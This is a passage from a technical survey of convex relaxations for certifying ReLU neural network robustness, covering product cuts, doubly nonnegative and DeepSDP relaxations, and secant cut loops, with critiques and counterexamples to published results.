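The slowdown was much smaller than the estimate predicts. On 6×100, the time rose by a factor of 1.7, whereas the estimate gives 6 even if every image stopped after the 10% round, and 17 for a solve at 20%. One likely reason is that the estimate covers constraints that can involve every matrix entry, while these cuts involve at most three. The estimate is therefore useful as a warning about how runtime can grow, but it predicts the runtime for sparse cuts poorly. Across the table, adding products multiplied the time by 1.1 to 2.5.

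Layer width also predicts running time poorly. LayerSDP took less time on the 8×1024 networks than on 9×100. With every neuron kept, the 8×1024 programs would have 3.15 million equalities between blocks alone, and the solver's system would take about 40 TB to store. Removing inactive neurons must have made these programs far smaller, so it helps to count the neurons that remain before choosing a fraction.

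Lan and colleagues also compare their results with β-CROWN, a verifier that propagates linear bounds and splits the problem on individual neurons. They quote 69.9% for it on 6×100 and 62.0% on 9×100, both below their own results with symbolic bounds. When they reran β-CROWN in 2023 on 100 images, it certified 78% and 69%. Compared with the rerun, the product constraints still have a clear lead on 6×100 but certify only one more image on 9×100.

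### The improvement from 0% to 82%

Lan and colleagues' abstract reports an improvement "from 0% to 82%" for networks of about 10,000 nodes. These figures are for the 8×1024 network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the 0% is the linear program's result. The paper gives no accuracy on this network for the same semidefinite program without products.

The same results table lists 80% for interval bound propagation, which carries interval bounds through to the output without optimization. Lan and colleagues took that number from *SoK* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2020), a survey and benchmark of certification methods. Such a simple method could do well because the network's designers used CROWN-IBP, which trains a network to have tight interval and linear bounds. In tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, *SoK* finds that interval propagation and the matching linear method certify many images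 on networks trained this way, while other methods often fail.

The 0% and the 80% cannot both be right for the same images and the same bounds. Every point that satisfies the linear program's constraints also lies within the interval bounds at every layer, so the linear program must certify every image that interval propagation certifies. In the CIFAR-10 results of *SoK*, a method that needs more than 60 seconds for an image counts as having failed. On the two smallest networks trained with CROWN-IBP, the linear program and interval propagation both certify 27% of images on one and 25% on the other. On the five others, the linear program certifies 0%, while interval propagation certifies between 28% and 38%. A 0% there can mean that the solver ran out of time. Lan and colleagues ran their own linear program and do not explain its 0%.

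The 80% figure is also doubtful, because Lan and colleagues reran interval propagation on 100 images for this network in 2023 and certified only 10%. The linear program again certified none, so the contradiction remains.

In the same 2023 table, LayerSDP certified 83% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ with sharper bounds and no products. The 2022 result, with products and interval bounds, was 82%. The two runs differ in both bounds and cuts, so they do not isolate the effect of the products, but they provide no evidence that the products were needed on this network.

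At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the 2022 table shows that adding the products certifies 26% of images, which equals the PGD limit listed. The 2023 paper reports a PGD accuracy of 34%, and LayerSDP certified 28% in that paper without products. A sound method cannot certify more images than withstand the attack, so 26% cannot be the limit for those 100 images. Lan and colleagues took the 26% limit from the *SoK* benchmark, which may have used a different sample.

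### The radius for 9×100

The abstract's other improvement, from 35% to 70%, better measures the effect of the products because it compares LayerSDP with and without them on 9×100, using symbolic bounds both times. But Lan and colleagues state a radius of 0.015 for this network, while Batten and colleagues, who produced the 35%, used 0.026. A smaller radius makes certification easier, so if the two experiments really used different radii, the improvement overstates the effect of the products.

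It is probably a slip. Lan and colleagues say they use the radii from Batten and colleagues' paper, and they copy its PGD accuracy of 86%. Batten and colleagues used 0.015 only for the networks with 200 neurons per layer. The 2023 papers by Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio and by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio both give 0.026 for 9×100.

The rise from 22% to 56% with interval bounds is the safer number to cite for the gain from the products on this network. Lan and colleagues ran both programs themselves, so the comparison would be fair even if the smaller radius was real.

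## Including every product: doubly nonnegative relaxations and quadratic-constraint multipliers

A user can impose all the product constraints at once instead of choosing among them. Brown and colleagues do this with the larger relaxation mentioned earlier, which requires every entry of the lifted matrix to be nonnegative. The resulting bound is often exact on small networks, but the program is far larger than any discussed so far.

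### Two nonnegative parts for each neuron

Every pre-activation is the difference between the neuron's activation and its slack, $z = x - s$. Brown and colleagues call these its positive and negative parts. For $z = 3$ the parts are 3 and 0, and for $z = -2$ they are 0 and 2. In these terms the three ReLU conditions become

$$x \ge 0, \qquad s \ge 0, \qquad xs = 0 .$$

Each input bound also gets a variable, the distance from the input to that bound. Stack the constant 1, the activations, the slacks and these distances into a vector $w$. In a true run no entry of $w$ is negative, and the lifted matrix is $P = ww^\top$. (Brown and colleagues split the inputs into two parts as well. Their printed equations multiply the first weight matrix by the positive part alone, which would turn negative inputs into zeros. Their worked example uses the difference of the parts, which is correct.)

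A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of rank-one matrices $w^{(k)}w^{(k)\top}$ with every vector $w^{(k)}$ nonnegative. Brown and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that minimizing the objective over completely positive matrices gives exactly $\gamma^*$, provided the program includes $P[x_js_j] = 0$ for every neuron and each linear equality together with its square. They derive this from a general theorem by Samuel Burer, but there is also a short direct argument. Any feasible $P$ is a sum of such rank-one matrices, so let $\xi_k$ be the entry of $w^{(k)}$ that corresponds to the constant 1.

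1. Suppose the program contains the equality $a^\top w = b$ and its square. Then $\sum_k \xi_k\, a^\top w^{(k)} = b$ and $\sum_k (a^\top w^{(k)})^2 = b^2$, while $\sum_k \xi_k^2 = 1$. These values make the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an equality, which forces $a^\top w^{(k)} = \xi_k b$ for every piece. This proves the result on squared equalities from the first section, their Theorem 4.2, which holds for pieces of any sign.
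2. The ReLU equation says that $\sum_k x^{(k)}s^{(k)} = 0$. No term is negative, so every term is zero.
3. A piece with $\xi_k > 0$, divided by $\xi_k$, therefore satisfies every equation of the network and every input bound, so it is a true run. A piece with $\xi_k = 0$ must vanish because the input set is bounded.
4. So $P$ is a weighted average of true runs, and a linear objective cannot fall below $\gamma^*$ on it.

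Step 2 fails in the basic relaxation because the errors of different pieces can cancel, as in the earlier example of a neuron that was always off. Nonnegative pieces cannot cancel this way.

Brown and colleagues give an example of an exact solution with rank greater than one. Their network has three hidden layers, and its minimum over a square of inputs is $-2$, attained at all four corners. The relaxation described next returned $-2.0002$, and a nonnegative factorization of its solution recovered the four corners. Such a factorization proves that the bound is exact, up to numerical error, and each of its terms gives a worst-case input.

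### From completely positive to doubly nonnegative

Even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so Theorem 4.1 doesn't make verification easy. The doubly nonnegative relaxation keeps all the equations but requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, which are both easy to check. This relaxation is the lowest level of a hierarchy due to Pablo Parrilo. The higher levels are tighter but need larger semidefinite programs.

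The two classes coincide for matrices with up to four rows. This makes the relaxation exact for a single neuron with one bounded input. The four quantities are $x$, $s$ and the two distances from $z$ to its bounds. The constant 1 is a multiple of the sum of those distances, so it doesn't need a fifth row.

A doubly nonnegative matrix with five rows can fail to be completely positive. One example, for five variables arranged in a ring, has 1 on the diagonal, 0.6 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. Its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.03, so it is doubly nonnegative. If it were completely positive, it would split into nonnegative rank-one pieces, and the zeros would limit each piece to at most two neighbouring variables. The pieces that produce 0.6 for one pair add at least 1.2 to the diagonal, so the five pairs need at least 6, but the diagonal sums to 5. The relaxation can therefore still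 contain false solutions, though they have to involve several variables.

The sign constraints imply many of the cuts from earlier sections. All four products that closed the gap in the hand-worked network are single entries of $P$, so the doubly nonnegative bound there is exactly 0. The constraints also handle stable neurons in the first hidden layer. If interval arithmetic gives such a neuron a lower bound $l \ge 0$, then $z - l$ is a weighted sum of input distances, and the sign constraints give $P[s(z-l)] \ge 0$. The ReLU equation gives $P[sz] = -P[s^2]$. Together, these give $-P[s^2] \ge l\,P[s] \ge 0$, so the slack's vector has length zero and $x = z$ holds in every product, which the triangle cut could not enforce.

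The same kind of argument gives the quadratic bound $x(u-x) \ge 0$ in the first hidden layer. It doesn't reach deeper layers, because $u - x$ for a hidden neuron is not a sum of variables in the program. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, state that the doubly nonnegative bound is never worse than the basic relaxation's. The argument here proves this for networks with up to two hidden layers, since the basic relaxation has no quadratic bound on the last one. For deeper networks the user should add the hidden bounds explicitly. Making both $u - x$ and $-l - s$ into variables also supplies the triangle cut at any layer, because

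$$(u-x)(-l-s) \;=\; u(z-l) - (u-l)x + xs .$$

The last term is zero after lifting, and the rest is the triangle cut multiplied by $u - l$.

### What earlier relaxations leave out

The basic relaxation has no sign constraints on products of parts from two different neurons, and the cuts of Lan and colleagues add only some of these constraints.

Brown and colleagues list a second omission, the squares of the network equations. These squares are missing from their rewritten version of the 2018 program, where the slack is a separate variable tied to the rest only by a linear equation. The original program substitutes $x - z$ for the slack, so the equation and its square hold automatically. The rewritten version is much looser. For one neuron with $z \in [-1, 1]$, it allows $x = 0.9$ at $z = -1$, because the vectors $\vec x = (0.9, 0.3)$ and $\vec s = (1.9, -5.7)$ are perpendicular and their heights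 differ by $-1$ as required. The original program forces $x = 0$ there.

Brown and colleagues generated 100 networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output, drew the weights uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, and computed the true minima by integer programming. The doubly nonnegative relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact. LayerSDP and DeepSDP were sometimes exact, the basic relaxation never was, and all three had median gaps orders of magnitude larger. They do not say whether they ran the baselines in the original or rewritten form. If they used the rewritten form, the comparison overstates the doubly nonnegative relaxation's advantage. On the one-layer random networks of Fazlyab and colleagues, the original basic relaxation exceeded the true value by only about 6%.

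Their ablation needs similar care. Dropping the sign constraints produced relative errors between 243 and 51,000, and dropping the squares of the network equations produced errors between 63 and 40,000. In this formulation the sign constraints include the product of an input's two distances, which is the only upper limit on the input's lifted square. Without that limit the input vectors can be arbitrarily long, and the program has no finite minimum if any output weight is negative. Without the squares, each slack vector is no longer tied to its neuron, and the same thing happens. The huge errors come from this unboundedness, so they don't measure how much the products between different neurons contribute to the bound.

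### The size of the program

With $N$ neurons (inputs included) and $m$ input bounds, the vector of Brown and colleagues has $2N + m$ entries besides the constant. This more than triples the number of rows for the 6×100 MNIST network, excluding the output scores. Part of the increase is avoidable. An input measured from its lower bound is already nonnegative, so it doesn't need to be split and only its distance to the upper bound must be added. The slacks can also be substituted out, as in the 2018 program.

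| Formulation for 6×100 | Rows of the lifted matrix | Entries with a sign constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Basic relaxation | 1,285 | none |
| Doubly nonnegative, as published | 4,137 | 8.56 million |
| Inputs measured from their lower bounds | 2,569 | 3.30 million |
| The same, with slacks and upper distances substituted out | 1,285 | 3.30 million |

Substitution leaves the bound unchanged and makes the paired equalities unnecessary, but each sign constraint on two slacks then contains two full rows of weights. Every version still has millions of sign constraints. By the dense estimate used earlier for interior-point solvers, 3.3 million constraints would need a system of about 44 terabytes. The full relaxation is therefore too large for these solvers on an ordinary image classifier.

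### Solving it by low-rank factorization

Zhang and colleagues avoid the large matrix by writing $P = YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This makes $P$ positive semidefinite automatically and reduces the number of unknowns to two per row. The sign constraints require every two rows of $Y$ to have a nonnegative dot product. The problem is no longer convex, so they use the general nonlinear solver KNITRO to search for a local minimum, starting from the values the network computes at the midpoint of the input set.

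The value the solver returns is an upper bound on $\gamma^*$, not a lower bound. Vectors in a plane whose pairwise dot products are all nonnegative fit inside a right angle, so a rotation can make all their coordinates nonnegative. Every doubly nonnegative matrix of rank two is therefore completely positive. By Theorem 4.1, such a matrix is a mixture of true runs, so its objective value is at least $\gamma^*$. In effect, the solver is running an attack with two network runs at once. The earlier 95% success rate on networks with 10 hidden neurons therefore measures how often the local search found the exact answer, and does not by itself show that the relaxation is tight.

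The valid bound comes from a separate certificate, a weighted sum of constraints like the one in the first section. The solver's weights, called multipliers, define a matrix $S$ equal to the objective minus the weighted constraints. If $S$ is positive semidefinite, then $YY^\top$ is a global minimum of the relaxation. Because $YY^\top$ is also a mixture of true runs, the relaxation is then exact for that query.

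The sign constraints complicate this step because many entries of $P$ are zero at a solution, so many constraints are active at once and the multipliers are not unique. The multipliers that KNITRO returns may give an $S$ with a negative eigenvalue even when other valid multipliers would not. Zhang and colleagues therefore search over all valid multipliers for those that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. This search is a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the original one. It can stop at the first positive semidefinite $S$, but for now it cancels most of the savings from the factorization. They also relax the multiplier conditions to match the solver's errors. A rigorous bound must allow for any remaining negative eigenvalue, for example by subtracting its size times the largest possible squared length of $w$.

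Zhang and colleagues note that a failed search proves the solution wrong only under an extra condition, such as the existence of a strictly feasible point. The program has no such point, because each equality paired with its square forces an eigenvalue of $P$ to zero. In the hand-worked network, for example, the bound of 0 is exact, but no finite weights certify it, so no choice of multipliers makes $S$ positive semidefinite.

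Their tests used random networks with two inputs. One series varied the width of a single hidden layer, and another added hidden layers of four neurons, with 100 networks per configuration. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, while the basic relaxation became looser as the networks grew. The two-column search reached the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the configuration. In 0.075% of queries the value matched the exact answer but the certificate search ran out of time. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks.

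They report running times only as a plot. The test networks are artificial, with $k$ inputs, $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons, $k$ outputs and all weights equal to 1, and the input set is a single point. The interior-point solver was faster at small sizes but ran out of memory at $k = 11$, which is 143 neurons counting inputs and outputs. The time for the factorized problem grew roughly linearly. These times exclude computing the certificate, which in its present form would run into the same memory limit.

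### Pairs of neurons in DeepSDP

DeepSDP, the dual framework of Fazlyab and colleagues, couples neurons with fewer constraints. It relies on the fact that the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If one neuron has a larger input than another, its output is at least as large, and the outputs differ by no more than the inputs do. For neurons $j$ and $k$, anywhere in the network, this gives

$$(x_j - x_k)\big((x_j - x_k) - (z_j - z_k)\big) \le 0 .$$

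Fazlyab and colleagues call this a repeated nonlinearity, because it uses the fact that the same function acts on both neurons. Since $x - z = s$, the second factor is $s_j - s_k$. Multiplying out gives

$$x_js_j - x_js_k - x_ks_j + x_ks_k \le 0 .$$

The first and last terms vanish by the ReLU equation, which leaves

$$P[x_js_k] + P[x_ks_j] \ge 0 .$$

Each pair constraint is thus the sum of two product constraints from the doubly nonnegative relaxation. Both products are nonnegative in every true run of the network, so imposing them separately is valid and at least as strong as imposing their sum.

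Brown and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, which is correct only before lifting. Take two neurons with separate inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and these vectors, whose first coordinate is the height along $\vec e$:

$$\vec x_1 = \big(\tfrac14, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\big), \quad \vec s_1 = \big(\tfrac34, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\big), \quad \vec x_2 = \big(\tfrac34, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\big), \quad \vec s_2 = \big(\tfrac14, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\big).$$

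They satisfy the basic relaxation and the triangle cuts. The two products are $P[x_1s_2] = -\tfrac18$ and $P[x_2s_1] = \tfrac38$. Their sum is positive, so this false solution satisfies the pair constraint, but it violates the separate constraints because the first product is negative.

In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) study certificates that can put any nonnegative weight on any product of two entries of $(1, s, x)$, and any weight, positive or negative, on the ReLU equations. They prove that this family contains every DeepSDP certificate. DeepSDP must give $x_js_k$ and $x_ks_j$ the same weight, and it has no weights for products of two activations or two slacks. The family also contains the O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers, a classical tool from control theory.

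Ebihara and colleagues also define a larger family, in which the weight matrix only has to be copositive, meaning that $v^\top Qv \ge 0$ for every nonnegative vector $v$. Copositive matrices are the dual counterpart of completely positive ones and are just as intractable, so Ebihara and colleagues use nonnegative weights in their computations. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) describes every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. For a layer of $n$ neurons, a constraint is valid exactly when $2^n$ matrices are all copositive. This description is useful for deriving new constraints, but a solver can't use the whole set for a layer of 100 neurons.

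### Which pairs tighten the bound

In their experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues found that dropping pairs within the same layer didn't loosen the bounds, and that adding products of two different input bounds didn't tighten them. Pairs in different layers made the bounds clearly tighter. Most pairs were redundant, but Fazlyab and colleagues leave open how to tell in advance which ones matter.

The hand-worked network behaves in the same way. The solution behind its bound of 0.207 satisfies the pair constraint for $a$ and $b$, which are in the same layer, since the sum is 0.086. It violates the constraint for $a$ and $c$, where the sum is $-0.043$, so adding the cross-layer pair lowers the bound. A gap of at least 0.086 remains, even if the user imposes every product of an activation and a slack separately. One solution that attains this value is

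$$\vec x = (0, 0.455), \quad \vec a = (0.207, 0.322), \quad \vec b = (0.207, -0.322), \quad \vec c = (0.293, 0.455).$$

Here $P[ab] = -0.061$ and $P[cb] = -0.086$. DeepSDP has no constraint on the product of two activations, so it allows this solution, which the doubly nonnegative relaxation excludes.

Fazlyab and colleagues also compared full DeepSDP with the basic relaxation on the random networks from the first section, where the true maximum averaged 1.07 with one hidden layer and 2.04 with two.

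| Hidden layers | DeepSDP bound | Basic relaxation bound | DeepSDP time | Basic relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| 2 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 8.3 s | 4.7 s |
| 3 | 11.08 | 12.21 | 34 s | 31 s |
| 4 | 47.74 | 54.15 | 79 s | 95 s |
| 5 | 218.8 | 266.3 | 165 s | 208 s |

At two layers, DeepSDP closes about 31% of the basic relaxation's gap. The pairs may not account for all of this, because DeepSDP also has constraints for stable neurons that the basic relaxation lacks, such as an exact equality for neurons that are always on.

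### When DeepSDP is exact without the pairs

The 2025 paper by Azuma and colleagues examines when DeepSDP has no gap even without pair constraints. Pair constraints are valid, so adding them preserves any such result. All the results are for networks with one hidden layer, without the quadratic bounds on activations.

For a single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 + b)$ whose input $x_0$ ranges over an interval, they prove exactness when the midpoint of the interval is at least $-b$. In terms of the pre-activation bounds, this means $u \ge -l$. The sphere formula shows that the condition is stricter than necessary. With the lifted square as large as the input bound allows, the highest output is

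$$\tfrac12\Big(P[z] + \sqrt{(l+u)P[z] - lu}\Big),$$

which is a concave function of $P[z]$. For $u > 0$ its maximum is at $P[z] = u$, where it equals the true value $u$, exactly when $-l \le 3u$.

For an input set that is a ball in Euclidean distance, Azuma and colleagues claim that DeepSDP is always exact. This is false. In one dimension a ball is an interval, and for $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ on $[-4, 1]$ the matrix

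$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac{7}{12} & \tfrac{25}{24} \\[2pt] \tfrac{7}{12} & \tfrac94 & \tfrac{25}{16} \\[2pt] \tfrac{25}{24} & \tfrac{25}{16} & \tfrac{25}{16} \end{pmatrix},$$

in the order $1, z, x$, is feasible. It gives an output of $25/24$, while the true maximum is 1. The proof replaces the activation vectors with their projections onto $\vec e$ but holds fixed some coefficients that depend on those vectors. Their theorem for boxes assumes that each neuron has its own input with weight 1. As stated it leaves out the single-neuron condition that its proof uses, so the same example contradicts it.

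The quadratic bound $x(u-x) \ge 0$ fixes the example because it forces $P[x] \le u$. A user who has activation bounds should include it and then need not check these conditions. The correct part of the box theorem covers neurons that share no inputs, for which cross-neuron constraints cannot improve the bound, so it does not justify dropping pairs from a deep network.

### Coupling all pairs destroys the sparsity

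A network like 6×100 has 500 hidden neurons and therefore 124,750 pairs, or 249,500 products if the user imposes them separately. DeepSDP without pairs can also be split into small blocks by layer, but including all pairs adds products between every two layers, which fills in the missing matrix entries that the decomposition relies on.

Even the constraint for a pair in neighbouring layers doesn't fit the two-layer blocks. Let $j$ be in layer 2 and $k$ in layer 3. The slack $s_k$ contains the activations of layer 2, so the product $x_js_k$ stays within layers 2 and 3. But $s_j$ contains the activations of layer 1, so $x_ks_j$ needs products between layers 1 and 3. Splitting the pair constraint lets the user keep $x_js_k$ and drop $x_ks_j$.

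The doubly nonnegative relaxation has a similar smaller version. It keeps the layer decomposition and requires nonnegativity only for products that the blocks can express: activations and slacks within a layer, and activations of one layer times activations or slacks of the next. Two layers of 100 neurons then have 39,800 of these constraints, compared with 49,800 in Lan and colleagues' full set, and the blocks stay the same size. This version omits products between distant layers, so Theorem 4.1 no longer describes its starting point, but every constraint is still valid. It keeps all four products that closed the gap in the hand-worked network. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it, so its effect on trained networks is unknown.

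## Nonconvex cuts: secants, eigenvectors and branching

Product constraints bound entries of the lifted matrix from above, but they do not impose the condition that the relaxation dropped. With $X$ as the block of products and $x$ as the vector of values, that condition is $X \preceq xx^\top$, which requires for every direction $v$ that

$$v^\top X v \;\le\; (v^\top x)^2 .$$

Each choice of $v$ gives one nonconvex cut, $s \le t^2$, where $t = v^\top x$ and $s = v^\top X v$. True runs lie on the parabola $s = t^2$. The relaxation allows every point on or above the parabola, while the cut allows only those on or below it, which form a nonconvex region. In the vector picture, $v$ combines the variables' vectors into one vector with height $t$ and squared length $s$. Its squared distance from the line through $\vec e$ is $s - t^2$, so the cut forces it onto that line.

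### Secants and their error

Suppose that $l \le t \le u$ on every true run. Between $l$ and $u$ the parabola lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so the secant inequality

$$s \;\le\; (l+u)\,t - lu$$

is valid and linear in the lifted matrix. The line exceeds the parabola by $(t-l)(u-t)$, which is largest at the midpoint, where it equals $h^2/4$ for an interval of width $h = u - l$. On $[-1, 2]$ the largest error is 2.25. Splitting the interval at 0.5 gives two pieces of width 1.5, each with its own secant and a largest error of 0.5625. In general, $k$ equal pieces divide the error by $k^2$.

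Without a split, the secant is a product constraint, the lifted form of $(t-l)(u-t) \ge 0$. If $l$ and $u$ come from interval arithmetic, $t - l$ and $u - t$ are weighted sums of distances between single variables and their bounds. A program that contains every product of two bounds therefore already implies the secant. When including all those products would take too much computation, the secant can summarize them in a single constraint. It adds information beyond those products when the bounds on $t$ are sharper than those from interval arithmetic, or when the interval is split.

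The always-off neuron from the first section has an input $z$ in $[-4, 0]$ and an output $x$ that is always 0, but the relaxation without an output bound allows $x = 0.5$. At that false solution, $X - xx^\top$ has one positive eigenvalue, with an eigenvector proportional to $(1, \tfrac12)$, so the natural direction for the cut is $t = z + x/2$. Over the relaxation, $t$ ranges from $-4$ to $0.05$. The false solution has $t = -0.75$ and $s = 5.25$, but the secant limits $s$ to 3.16 at that $t$, so the cut excludes it.

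| Secants on $t = z + x/2$ | Largest output allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| One, over the whole interval | 0.346 |
| Two equal pieces | 0.178 |
| Four equal pieces | 0.094 |

With two or more pieces, the value is the worst over the pieces. Halving the pieces reduces the secant error by a factor of four but the output bound only by a factor of about two, because the output error grows like the square root of the secant error.

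### Turning "either–or" into a linear cut

After the split of $[-1,2]$, every true run satisfies one of two pairs of conditions: $-1 \le t \le 0.5$ with $s \le -0.5t + 0.5$, or $0.5 \le t \le 2$ with $s \le 2.5t - 1$. A convex program cannot impose this either-or condition directly. It can include linear inequalities that hold on both pieces, but those in $t$ and $s$ alone do not tighten the relaxation, because the points $(-1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$ belong to different pieces and the segment between them is the original secant. A new cut has to use the split together with the program's other constraints.

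Saxena, Bonami and Lee (2008), in *Convex Relaxations of Non-Convex Mixed Integer Quadratically Constrained Programs*, developed this approach for general quadratic problems. They compare it to integer programming, where replacing "each variable is 0 or 1" by its convex hull gives only a box. Their tool is a cut-generating linear program. Stack all the entries of $x$ and $X$ into one vector $\chi$, and let $A\chi \ge b$ be the linear constraints of the relaxation. Let $D_q\chi \ge d_q$ describe piece $q$ and $\chi^*$ be the false solution to remove. The program is

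$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\;\; & \alpha^\top \chi^* - \beta \\
\text{s.t.}\;\; & \alpha = A^\top \mu_q + D_q^\top \nu_q, \quad \beta \le b^\top \mu_q + d_q^\top \nu_q, \quad \mu_q, \nu_q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every piece } q,
\end{aligned}
$$

with one more equation to fix the scale of the cut. The multipliers $\mu_q$ and $\nu_q$ prove that $\alpha^\top\chi \ge \beta$ holds on piece $q$. Since the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ serve every piece, the inequality holds for every true run. A negative optimum means that $\chi^*$ violates it.

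Ma and Sojoudi brought the method to neural networks. Their loop works as follows:

1. Solve the basic relaxation.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $X - xx^\top$ whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold. These are the directions in which the solution violates the missing condition most.
3. For each eigenvector, solve two more semidefinite programs to find the smallest and largest $t$.
4. Divide that interval into equal pieces and solve the cut-generating program. Keep the cut if the optimum is negative.
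5. Solve the relaxation again with all the cuts found so far, and return to step 2.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that splitting the range of $t$ into equal pieces minimizes the total area between the parabola and the secants. Saxena and colleagues instead split at the current solution's value of $t$. Both secants meet the parabola there, so the solution violates both.

A single secant along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$ removes the solution only if $\mu > (t-l)(u-t)$, so even a large violation may not yield a cut when the interval $[l,u]$ is wide. Saxena and colleagues therefore also use a mixed-integer program to search combinations of the violated eigenvectors for a direction with a narrow interval.

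Anyone who implements the loop from Ma and Sojoudi's paper should correct four details:

- The paper takes eigenvectors of $xx^\top - X$ with positive eigenvalues. The relaxation guarantees that this matrix has none. Saxena and colleagues give the correct sign.
- The cut-generating program has $\alpha \ge A^\top\mu_q + D_q^\top\nu_q$ in place of the equation. This is sound only if no variable can be negative. With a negative input, raising its coefficient in $\alpha$ can produce a cut that removes true runs.
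- The paper defines $Q$ as a number of division points, which makes $Q+1$ pieces, but the program lists conditions for only $Q$. A cut that ignores one piece may be invalid there.
- Each piece contains the secant but not the interval for $t$. Positive semidefiniteness would supply the interval, because $t^2 \le s$ and the secant together force $l \le t \le u$. The cut-generating program lacks that condition, so the interval has to be written in.

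More generally, a linear program cannot contain $X \succeq xx^\top$ exactly, so a nonnegative optimum proves only that the listed linear constraints yield no cut. Ma and Sojoudi state in Theorem 1 that no cut exists at all, which is too strong. For the always-off neuron, cuts that used every constraint would reach the same 0.178 as solving the two pieces separately, because a linear objective has the same worst value over two sets as over their convex hull. Saxena and colleagues approximate the semidefinite condition with quadratic inequalities built from the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues.

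### Which exactness claims hold

Every bound from the loop is sound, and because the cuts accumulate, no round gives a worse bound than the one before. As the number of pieces goes to infinity, the secants recover the nonconvex cut in one direction. Ma and Sojoudi then draw the stronger conclusions that a violated eigenvector always yields a linear cut in that limit, and that infinitely many rounds with infinitely many pieces reach the true optimum.

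The first conclusion is false. A counterexample is maximizing $x - z/2$ over $z \in [-1, 1]$ with $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. The equal mixture of the runs at $z = 1$ and $z = -1$ is an optimal solution of the relaxation. It violates the nonconvex cut in the direction $(2, 1)$, since $X - xx^\top$ has the eigenvalue 1.25, but no valid linear inequality can remove a mixture of true runs. The lack of a cut is harmless here because the bound of 0.5 is already exact, but it breaks the proof of convergence, which relies on always finding another cut. Even if an endless sequence of cuts strictly improved the bound each time, the bound could still converge to a limit above the true value.

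For finitely many pieces, the paper guarantees a strict improvement if the objective's coefficient vector lies in the null space of the lifted matrix, and says that large networks often satisfy this condition. The objective value would then be zero, because of the matrix row for the constant 1. A bound of zero already certifies the property in Ma and Sojoudi's convention, so the guarantee never applies to an undecided query.

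Saxena and colleagues prove that the exact convex hull of the true solutions can be reached by working through any complete set of perpendicular directions, one at a time. For each direction, the procedure imposes the nonconvex cut and then takes the full convex hull before moving to the next. Each step is difficult. They expect that optimizing a linear function with even one nonconvex cut is NP-hard, and a handful of linear cuts does not replace a full convex hull.

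### The Iris experiments

Ma and Sojoudi tested the loop for up to 10 rounds on classifiers for Iris, a dataset with four measurements per flower. They also ran a penalty method that targets only the nonconvex cut in the direction of the objective.

| Hidden layers | $Q$ | Radius | Basic relaxation | With the loop | Penalty method | Trace gap, basic → loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 0 → about 0 |
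| 10 | 5 | 0.15 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 31.15 → 27.09 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.075 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 491.71 → 61.1 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.075 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 513.71 → 70.05 |

The percentages are shares of data points certified. All are multiples of 20, and the paper plots bounds for five points per network, so 80% probably means four points out of five. The basic relaxation does not depend on $Q$, but its trace gap differs between the two 15-layer rows. The rows may therefore use different points, so the extra pieces may not be the only reason for the rise from 60% to 100%.

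The trace gap, the sum of the eigenvalues of $X - xx^\top$, measures distance from rank one, but it predicts certification poorly. On the 10-layer network, the penalty method lowered the gap to 20.42, further than the loop did, but certified nothing. A bound improves when cuts remove the false solutions that affect the objective, even if the matrix stays far from rank one.

The 0% baseline is also hard to interpret, because simpler constraints might have closed part of the same gap. Ma and Sojoudi say that only the input bounds are known in advance and do not explain how they obtained bounds for the hidden layers. The basic relaxation is very loose without hidden-layer bounds, and their version also lacks triangle cuts.

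On the 10-layer network, the loop took 143 to 166 seconds per point, with about 60% of that time spent generating cuts. That share would grow on image classifiers. For the 6×100 MNIST network, $\chi$ has about 826,000 entries when the relaxation uses a single matrix, so with six pieces the cut-generating program for one direction would contain about five million equations. Ma and Sojoudi suggested specialized sparse solvers but did not build one.

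### One direction per neuron

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio avoid both the eigenvector search and the cut-generating program by fixing the directions in advance. They start from LayerSDP and look at the quadratic part of one neuron's ReLU equation, $x_j^2 - x_j\,w^\top x_i$, where $w$ is the neuron's row of weights and $x_i$ the previous layer. As a matrix this is

$$Q_j = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -w/2 \\ -w^\top/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

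They prove that it has at most one negative eigenvalue. Solving $\lambda^2 - \lambda - \|w\|^2/4 = 0$ gives that eigenvalue explicitly, along with its direction:

$$\lambda = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 + \|w\|^2}}{2}, \qquad t_j = w^\top x_i + \kappa\, x_j, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{1 + \|w\|^2} - 1 .$$

For a neuron with a single weight of 1, the direction is $z + 0.414x$. The eigenvector of the always-off neuron's false solution gave $z + 0.5x$, so the fixed direction is close to the one a search would have found.

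One direction per neuron is enough for exactness. Let $N = X - xx^\top$ for the two layers concerned, and let $v$ be the unit vector along $t_j$. The lifted ReLU equation holds, so for the values alone

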